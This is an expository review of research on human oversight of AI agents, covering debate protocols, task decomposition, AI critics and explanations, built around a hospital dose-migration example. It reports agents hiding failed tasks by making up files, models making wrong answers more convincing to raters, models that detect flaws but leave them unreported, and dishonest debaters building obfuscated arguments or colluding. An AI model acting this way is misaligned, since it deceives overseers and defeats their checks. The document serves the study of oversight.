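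Reviewers who are neither tired nor biased may also stop reading carefully because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and careful reading takes 20 seconds, a user has to read for about 55 hours to find one. Someone who has seen fifty harmless requests in a row may sensibly decide to spend her time on something else. Her approval is then as uninformative as a tired reviewer's, but the remedy is different. A break should help only the tired reviewer, and coming across a few dangerous requests should help only the one who expects no danger. Anthropic's figures fit both explanations.

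Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one action in the middle of a plan already under way. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to learn it. They cite, among other evidence, developers' reports that supervising an agent is dull and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people catch bad plans, so Anthropic's test is stronger evidence on that point.

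People who sense that they can't check everything have to choose where to look, and they may choose badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, examining borderline cases, or concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The study was done to design an interface and didn't report a comparison of these approaches, so it doesn't establish which one finds the most errors. But the AI is unlikely to make its mistakes on the enjoyable answers. On Friday evening, the manager might spend an hour on the staff rota, which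 she understands, and two minutes on the dose conversion.

### When approvals train the next planner

This section has so far assumed that the AI does nothing to make review harder. But Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and the raters judged answers to questions and short programs, not plans.

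Later work has extended the concern to agents, though less directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted the more flattering models. They also cite a study in which agents that couldn't finish a task hid the failure, for example by making up a file or quietly replacing a source they couldn't reach. An overseer who relies on such an agent's own report will approve work that failed.

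Mitchell and colleagues combine these points into a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. Developers count the approvals as successes and train on them, and the next model produces more plans of that kind, which overseers then examine even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI trying to deceive anyone, as long as approval doesn't reliably reflect quality and developers train on approved plans.

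Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop in agents that write long plans, and developers could break the loop by checking a sample of approvals against an independent measure of quality or by relying less on ratings from tired people. Many developers already use AI systems to rate outputs instead, but Mitchell and colleagues note that human feedback then does less to correct the model.

At the hospital, the loop might start with a small difference in wording. Suppose some versions of the plan list every children's prescription that will change, and others say only "converted dose units to match the new catalogue". Managers who see the list ask questions and postpone the migration, but those who see the short version sign. If the developer trains the next planner on those signatures, that planner will learn to leave out the list.

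## Can a short check replace reading the whole plan?

The manager wouldn't have to read the whole list of prescriptions if another AI had a reason to show her the one that would make her reject the plan. This is the idea behind debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Computer scientists have since worked out how little the judge has to read, and what has to be true for her verdict to be correct.

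### How a debate works

The two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and that system wins.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. They continue until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

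The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches and flight times. Bob wins if he refutes one point that Alice's answer depends on, even if she made ten others. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii when Alaska starts to look bad, because she would be conceding that her answer was wrong.

A person who can't judge a move in Go could use the same method by having two copies of a strong program play on from that move, then counting the score at the end. The winning side probably had the better position, even if she understood none of the moves.

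Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training Alice and Bob to win should teach them to be honest, because a lie would be easy for the opponent to refute. Experiments must test whether the claim holds for real people and AI systems. If the training works, developers don't need to hold a debate every time they use the system, since Alice's opening answer should already be one she could defend.

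### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also studied debate with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

A fast judge working alone can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI shows her a solution, she can also settle problems in NP, because their solutions are quick to check. Adding a second AI lets her settle harder problems, because the first AI's statement has to hold up against every reply the second could make. Each extra round lets her settle harder problems still. If debates can be longer for longer questions, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, provided that both AIs play perfectly.

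PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a limited number of moves. A computer can try every continuation in turn and reuse the same memory for each, although this might take billions of years. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

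A debate can settle a question that the judge couldn't settle alone, such as how many primes there are below one million. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose Alice claims that it is 78,500. The rules require her to give separate counts for below and above 500,000 that add up to her total. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

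Irving and colleagues treat the PSPACE result as an analogy, because no real AI system plays perfectly. In every round of the example, Bob had to know which half was wrong, so he had to be able to count the primes himself.

### Checking one step in a million

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question or the debate, to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

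The main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation behind her answer. Bob goes through it and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

To count the bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the calculation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. (An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.) If the circuit has *size* gates, Bob needs log₂(size) bits to name one of them. The judge reads those bits, then reads what Alice wrote for that gate and for its two inputs, which is three more. So

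bits read ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

A calculation of about a million steps (2²⁰) needs at most 23 bits, and one of about a trillion steps (2⁴⁰) needs at most 43.

If Alice starts from true inputs and gets a false result, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, any step he points to will pass the check. The judge can therefore reach the correct verdict without knowing what the calculation is for.

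The judge couldn't manage with much less reading. Where she looks next can depend on what she has already read, so if she reads 20 bits, there are at most 2²⁰ − 1 different places she might look. If the right answer depends on every bit of the question, all of those bits must be among these places, because changing a bit she never reads could change the right answer without changing her verdict. For a question of n bits, she must read at least about log₂(n) bits, which is 20 for a question of a million bits. Letting her choose places at random would lower this minimum by at most three bits, even if her verdict could be wrong up to a third of the time.

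Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove that if debate can decide a problem efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads only O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. (The class of such problems is PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE.) The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out how an ordinary judge would work through it, and Bob points to one step of what she wrote. If the ordinary judge would need n³ steps, the new judge reads at most 3 log₂(n) + 3 bits, or about 63 for a question of a million bits. The figure of around 20 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention for such a question, however complex the problem, is the minimum. The number they prove to be sufficient also grows slowly with the size of the calculation.

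The logarithm grows slowly, which is encouraging for the manager. Naming one step out of 400 takes 9 bits, and naming one out of 4,000 takes 12. So if Bob can find the flaw, making the plan ten times as long adds little to her reading, though it means more work for Alice and Bob, who still have to write and check every step.

(The term cross-examination has an older meaning in this field. When Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, tried out debates between people, a debater could keep changing what an ambiguous statement meant. Their version of cross-examination lets the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, who doesn't know how the debate went on and so can't adjust the answer to fit.)

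### Can Bob afford to check everything?

The results so far assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops this assumption and includes calculations that involve human judgement. A later post about that work, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, predicts whether a human expert would find clear methodological flaws in each study and writes her predictions down with the rest of her steps. The other debater, Bob, points to one step, and the judge asks a human at most one question.

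Under these conditions, lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the honest side can win this kind of debate with only slightly more computing than the task takes, even against an opponent that uses far more.

But Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and the result may be impossibly long. An AI system may have learned a shortcut from an enormous amount of data, and an explanation of it that a person could follow might be as long as the data. The hospital's AI may use patterns from thousands of earlier migrations, and it couldn't set out those patterns in full by Friday evening.

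The obvious remedy is to write out only the disputed part, as in the debate about primes. Alice offers a few large claims that together imply her answer, Bob picks one, and Alice splits it into smaller claims. They repeat this until they reach a bottom-level claim, which is simple enough for the human to judge directly. The debate can be short again because Alice doesn't have to expand the undisputed claims, but Bob now has to know which claim to pick.

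### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

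They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but there is no known quick way to find them. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it has none. She splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picks again. Alice and Bob will almost certainly end on a small range that really contains no factor, and the judge will see that Alice was right about it.

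Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics debates, where a dishonest debater can follow a general method. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the answer rests on many plausible claims, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

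A judge can hardly tell such a dishonest argument from an honest one. Either way, she sees a long, complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no fatal flaw, and another who says it probably does. Any step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it isn't. At the hospital, Bob might have learned that such migration plans usually lead to somebody getting the wrong dose, without being able to say where that happens in this one. If he tells the manager this, she can't act on it with much confidence, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a safe plan.

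Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to expose a flaw if the argument were wrong. That requires the argument to be short, or sturdy enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified this way. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something, but they are much less often able to write out reasons that a layperson could check step by step.

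### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach one a human can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction.

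Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that part in the same way, his error at the next level is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can locate. Bob wins this debate under the new rules, though he would probably have lost it under the old ones.

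Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who may not be able to find a bug by reading, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test would convince Bob.

Bob can also use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten parts are true and the claim needs every one of them, he can still give each part 90% and call the whole claim false. Alice can then correct any one of his estimates by only 0.1. To win, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If she can find only unstable arguments, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely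 on many imprecise judgements.

The guarantee also covers only Bob's average result over many questions, so he may still lose on a particular one. It holds only if training reaches a state where Alice has settled on a strategy and Bob has found the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists, but their proof constructs him with a procedure nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. Their upper limit on the computing he needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion, though a real Bob might need much less computing.

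An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. She loses at once if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, by a fixed rule, and she has to defend it.

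Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some subject support an assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If her majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has slightly more than a 1/4 chance of picking one of these 17. If he picks 11, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

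If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. The new protocol lets him reject this argument as too sensitive instead of checking it.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, called the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of mistakes that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If he then picks a part at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. When two thirds of the papers are said to support a majority claim, ρ is about 4. When a conclusion needs all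 q of its parts, a single mistake could overturn it, so every part must have a weight of 1 and ρ = q. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which parts are false.

If Alice's argument has d levels, Bob has to pick a false part at every level to reach a false bottom-level claim. His chance of doing so in one run of the debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of runs he needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ. The table gives the figures for an argument with 99 parts per claim and ρ = 4, if the judge has two minutes for the claim at the end of each run.

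| Levels (d) | Bottom-level claims in the whole argument | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 6.4 hours |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 102 hours |

With five levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, whereas checking the whole argument would mean judging 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims. The short check would still take 102 hours, which is far too long for one evening.

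Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for arguments this sensitive. To be right 95% of the time, someone has to check at least 0.9ρᵈ bottom-level claims, which is about 920 in the last row. This is true even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which people can consult but can't look inside.

However, this minimum counts Bob's checks as well as the judge's. If Bob can accurately predict how the manager would judge each claim, he could do nearly all the checking himself and show her only a claim he expects her to reject.

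The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate. Its guarantees apply to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But it handles the same kinds of problem, so an honest Alice still loses if she has only a sensitive argument.

The hospital's plan has this problem. The argument that it is safe because each of its 400 steps is safe has the highest sensitivity possible for an argument of 400 parts, ρ = 400. If a single step were dangerous, Bob would be no more likely to find it than a reviewer who picked a step at random, who would have a 1 in 400 chance.

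The AI could make its plan easier to check by restructuring its argument around the redundancy that protects the patients. Suppose no child will get a wrong dose as long as at least two of three safeguards work: a rehearsal on copied data, a pharmacist who compares every dose with the old system, and an alarm for unusual doses. If the conclusion that no child will get a wrong dose is false, at least two safeguards don't work, so a random pick finds a faulty one at least two thirds of the time (ρ = 1.5). The manager would still need a way to check whether a given safeguard works.

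Some claims depend on every step being correct, as a mathematical proof does. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters supply proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for less precise evidence.

### A correct verdict on a plan she doesn't understand

On Friday evening, Alice tells the manager that every child will get the same dose on Monday as today. Bob points to a two-year-old on the children's ward who weighs 12 kilograms. The old system prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 180 milligrams for this child, but Bob says the new system would show a flat 500 after step 212. Alice replies that a later step recalculates the doses from the patients' weights. Bob answers that step 90 will have moved the weights to an archive by then. Alice says step 90 moves only the weights of patients who have gone home. They now disagree about a single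 line of step 90. The manager reads that line, sees that it applies to all patients, and rejects the plan.

The overseer withheld her approval from a bad 400-step plan after reading one line of it. She doesn't know why the weights have to go into an archive, how the AI matched the drugs to the new catalogue, or how to repair the plan. She needed to understand only the point in dispute to make the right decision.

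Irving and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the judge has to decide whether a proof is correct when it runs to several thousand pages and concerns mathematics she has never seen. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other, Bob, defends the lemma. The debate narrows until the judge only has to decide whether one sentence follows from three others. She may be able to see that it does without knowing what the words mean. Alice can't then move on to another lemma, because she claimed that this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at such checks.

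The theorems assume that the human judges the bottom-level claims correctly. The manager can read a line of a plan and multiply 15 by 12, but she would have needed the pharmacist if the debate had ended on whether 500 milligrams would harm a two-year-old. People also tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time, but the vote helps much less if they share a bias.

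Everyone must also agree in advance on how the smaller claims settle the larger one. This is easy when the larger claim is that most papers support an assumption, but much harder when it is that the migration is safe enough to go ahead, because the manager has to weigh the risk of a wrong dose against the risks of keeping the old system.

Chance makes this harder still. Suppose each of the 400 steps has a 99% chance of going smoothly. Alice could describe a weekend on which they all do. Bob couldn't call any single step implausible, yet the chance of such a weekend is less than 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Irving and colleagues left this problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with a narrower version, in which the human judgements themselves are partly random. The two debaters generate the random outcomes together, so neither can choose them.

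Finally, the judge needs an opponent who is able and motivated to find the flaw. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob's job is easier when the argument is sturdy, because he can then rely on random picks. He still has to work out how sensitive the argument is and try to win. Developers can make Alice and Bob equally capable by using two copies of the same model, but then Bob will probably miss whatever Alice missed. He might also learn to cooperate with her if the rules ever rewarded them both for agreeing, which is why one side's gain in a debate is always the other's loss.

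The manager depends on Bob much more when she approves a plan than when she rejects one, because she has seen the flaw in a plan she rejects but knows only that Bob's best objection failed against a plan she approves. If Bob would expose a fatal flaw in 90% of bad plans and would never talk her out of a good one, her approval would cut the odds that a plan is bad to a tenth of what they were. That would be good enough if 90% of the AI's plans were good and a bad one did 50 times as much harm as a good one did good, since she would break even by stopping 82% of the bad ones. The theorems can't establish whether a real Bob would find 90% of the flaws or whether she would recognise them when he did, so researchers have to measure both in experiments.

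## Do decomposition, AI critiques and explanations help people judge more?

The manager may be able to get help from AI without staging a debate. An AI could split the plan into questions small enough for her to answer, point out the plan's flaws, or explain the plan to her.

Such help might make her judge plans more accurately or understand them better, and it can do one without the other. Suppose an assistant that is right 95% of the time tells her to reject the migration, and she obeys. She will usually be right, but she will have learned nothing about the doses. If she instead spends Friday afternoon studying how the hospital calculates children's doses, she will understand the plan better, but she may still approve it because she never reaches step 212. Her accuracy is what protects the patients on Monday, but if she always obeys the assistant, she will repeat all its mistakes, and she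 needs some understanding to catch them. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy, which is easier to score.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification for tasks too large for one person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. A person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions, puts them to copies of the AI being trained, and combines their answers into one. Developers then train the AI to give that combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved AI.

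At first the AI's answers are useless, so she can answer only questions she could have answered alone. The AI learns to copy those answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that the AI can answer, and the AI learns to copy her new answers too. If every question splits into five and the process goes six levels deep, the AI imitates a team that answers 5⁶, or 15,625, tiny questions for each large one.

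Nobody on this imaginary team has to see the whole problem. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in carrying out the design in a hundred-page document. The person could ask narrower and narrower questions until each depends on an isolated fact in the document. The manager's question of whether any child's dose will change could be split into one question for each drug, then into questions about single entries in the two catalogues.

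Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A fixed program split the questions in place of a person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other AI needed tens of millions of correct answers. Teaching an AI to split problems may therefore take people much less work than showing it the solutions. But no person took part, so the experiments didn't measure human accuracy or understanding.

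*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to rating an AI's work. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an AI on a narrow task they can rate unaided. That AI helps them rate a second AI on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on.

Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give it a single rating would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can also rate the assistants. At the hospital, one assistant could list every dose that changes, and another could trace which data each step needs.

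The list of aspects has to be complete, because the AI in training may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates. If no assistant checks the medicine labels, training doesn't reward the planner for keeping them bilingual. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list and another name what is missing.

With either method, the person does a shrinking share of the work. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only their direct reports. They expect the user to leave more and more details to AI systems she has come to trust. If this works, she could get better at telling good plans from bad ones while understanding less of each plan.

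### Do all judgements split?

Some judgements may not divide into parts that people can settle separately. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about how to solve climate change. It may lead to complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. In that case, the subquestions are no easier than the original question.

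The hospital's plan is difficult in another way, because steps 90 and 212 can each pass a separate check even though the plan fails. The manager could expose the fault by adding a subquestion for every step about which later steps need the data it removes. So the judgement can be split into subquestions, but only by someone who realises that steps can interfere in this way.

Christiano and colleagues accept that working on the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but argue that splitting only has to help a little. If ten copies of the AI working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers can be used to train a better AI. The finished AI doesn't have to split problems, and may learn to judge a plan as a whole. But the manager would then have no subquestions to look at, so even if the AI's judgement was good, she would again be relying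 on knowledge she doesn't share.

Errors may also build up. Suppose an answer depends on five subanswers, each of those on five more, and so on for three levels, which makes 125 answers at the bottom. If each has a 99% chance of being right, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the final answer has only a 28% chance of being right. In the computing puzzles, each extra level reduced accuracy only slightly. Leike and colleagues suggest training some AI systems to find and correct mistakes, but leave open whether that would be enough.

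These are mostly arguments about what people could do. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into parts. Researchers could test this by giving a group of people a plan with a known fault that involves two steps far apart in the plan, showing each person only a few pages, and comparing the group's verdict with that of someone who read the whole plan.

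### Asking an AI to find the flaws

Critiques require less of the overseer than decomposition does, because she doesn't have to divide the plan into parts. An AI lists what may be wrong, and she decides which of its criticisms are right.

Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested whether AI critiques help people find faults in summaries of texts a few pages long. They paid people to find as many faults in each summary as they could. In half the reviews, the reviewer also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted and tried to make hard to notice. Reviewers found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them.

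The planted flaws matter because a longer list of criticisms might only show that people accept whatever a model suggests. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from reviewers with help and 73% from reviewers without it, so the extra criticisms were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

If the reviewers had approved every summary whose planted flaw they missed, the help would have reduced P(approve if bad) from 0.73 to 0.55. That is a real improvement, but it means stopping only 45% of bad summaries, far below the 82% of bad plans that the manager has to stop when the stakes are high and 90% of the AI's plans are good. The models were weak by today's standards, but the task also wasn't very hard, since the reviewers could read the whole text in a few minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that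 the result may not carry over to harder tasks. The experiment measured how many flaws the reviewers found but didn't test whether they understood the text any better.

### Flaws the model detects but doesn't report

An assistant can only help with flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well their model could recognise a bad summary with how well it could describe the summary's flaws.

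Researchers had a model write two summaries of the same text, then chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written criticisms, which people rated for validity and seriousness, and favoured the summary with the less serious problem. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the criticisms, so the estimates seem to have reflected something about the summaries that people couldn't learn from the criticisms. This gap was about as large for the most capable models as for weaker ones.

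The gap could have a harmless explanation. The model may have learned to recognise a careless author's writing style, which would improve its estimate without giving it a specific flaw to report. The gap also depended on the task. The criticisms did better than the estimates on addition problems and a reading-comprehension test, where a mistake is easy to point to.

In a more harmful version, an AI rates the hospital's plan as probably dangerous but lists only spelling mistakes when the manager asks what is wrong. She would do better to ask for its rating as well. A rating she can't check gives her little to act on, but it could be a reason to postpone the migration and look further.

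### Critics for code and for science

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Programmers first added subtle bugs to this code, recorded them, and checked that an existing critic missed each one at least some of the time. They then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell a review that found one from a review that only sounded convincing.

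CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs than other paid programmers did. Those programmers had a median of five years' experience with the language and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. When they started from CriticGPT's review, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their main contribution was to remove some of CriticGPT's imaginary bugs and trivial complaints.

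McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews caught more real bugs but also included more imaginary ones, and this trade-off is hard to avoid. If a critic wrongly objected to 5% of the hospital's 400 steps, the manager would have to investigate 20 false alarms as well as the real fault, and she knows much less about doses than those programmers knew about code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second person who saw its review rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without a review, a second person did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it was, because the 24% excludes answers in which it found nothing wrong. Still, the results suggest that human raters had approved many faulty training examples.

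Most of the code was short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines. They measured the quality of the reviews, and a programmer could improve her review by keeping an AI comment she didn't fully understand.

AI critics have since been tested on much longer documents. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and the rest from three AI models. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Part of the difference may be because the models were told to make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas the average human reviewer made nearly nine and probably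 included more minor ones.

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but about a quarter of the issues they raised were ones no human had mentioned. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans, so a hospital would gain less from adding a second AI critic than from adding a second pharmacist. A common cause of the models' mistakes was losing track of details across a long paper and its supplementary files, so they might also miss a fault that lies in steps 90 and 212 of a plan.

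Kim and colleagues measured how good the criticisms were, but didn't test whether an editor who read them would make a better decision. A good critique could even make readers less independent. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading an AI's detailed critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed because the critique was right or because it determined which issues they thought about, and the trial was too small to tell which.

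### When an explanation only persuades

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether a participant learned some physics from the conversation, say, or only noticed that the model contradicted itself.

Explanations can make people agree with an AI without helping them understand. Lumbroso discusses a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People and the AI together did no better than they had without explanations.

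The Bayes formula shows why this can be worse than no help. If the manager normally approves 70% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, her approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. If well-written explanations raise both approval rates by 15 percentage points, the multiplier becomes 0.55/0.85, or 0.65. She then approves more good plans, but her approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good.

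The form of the explanation seems to matter. Lumbroso reports that Valerie Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that people got no better at telling good advice from bad when a display showed how much each feature of a case had counted towards the AI's recommendation. The display gave them numbers but nothing they could check. Explanations that used examples let people reason about the case for themselves, and their decisions improved. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar with language models. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources they could check and inconsistencies they could notice helped them tell the two apart.

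For step 212, the explanation "converted dose units to match the new catalogue" mostly persuades. A list of three children's doses before and after the change lets the manager compare them.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this difference with fact-checking. They collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

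The checker was more accurate than ordinary people recruited online, except on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore kept its verdicts when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| People without help (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
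| The AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| The checker, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the checker's evidence | 91.3% | about 85% |

The last figure in the table is estimated from the overall accuracy. It suggests that an assistant can help people a lot even if it is less accurate than they are, as long as it shows them the right things. Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help. When people saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

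As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. An overseer who has reviewed fifty migrations may therefore need different help from one who has reviewed none. A hospital that chose its AI assistant by testing it on beginners might be making its experts less accurate.

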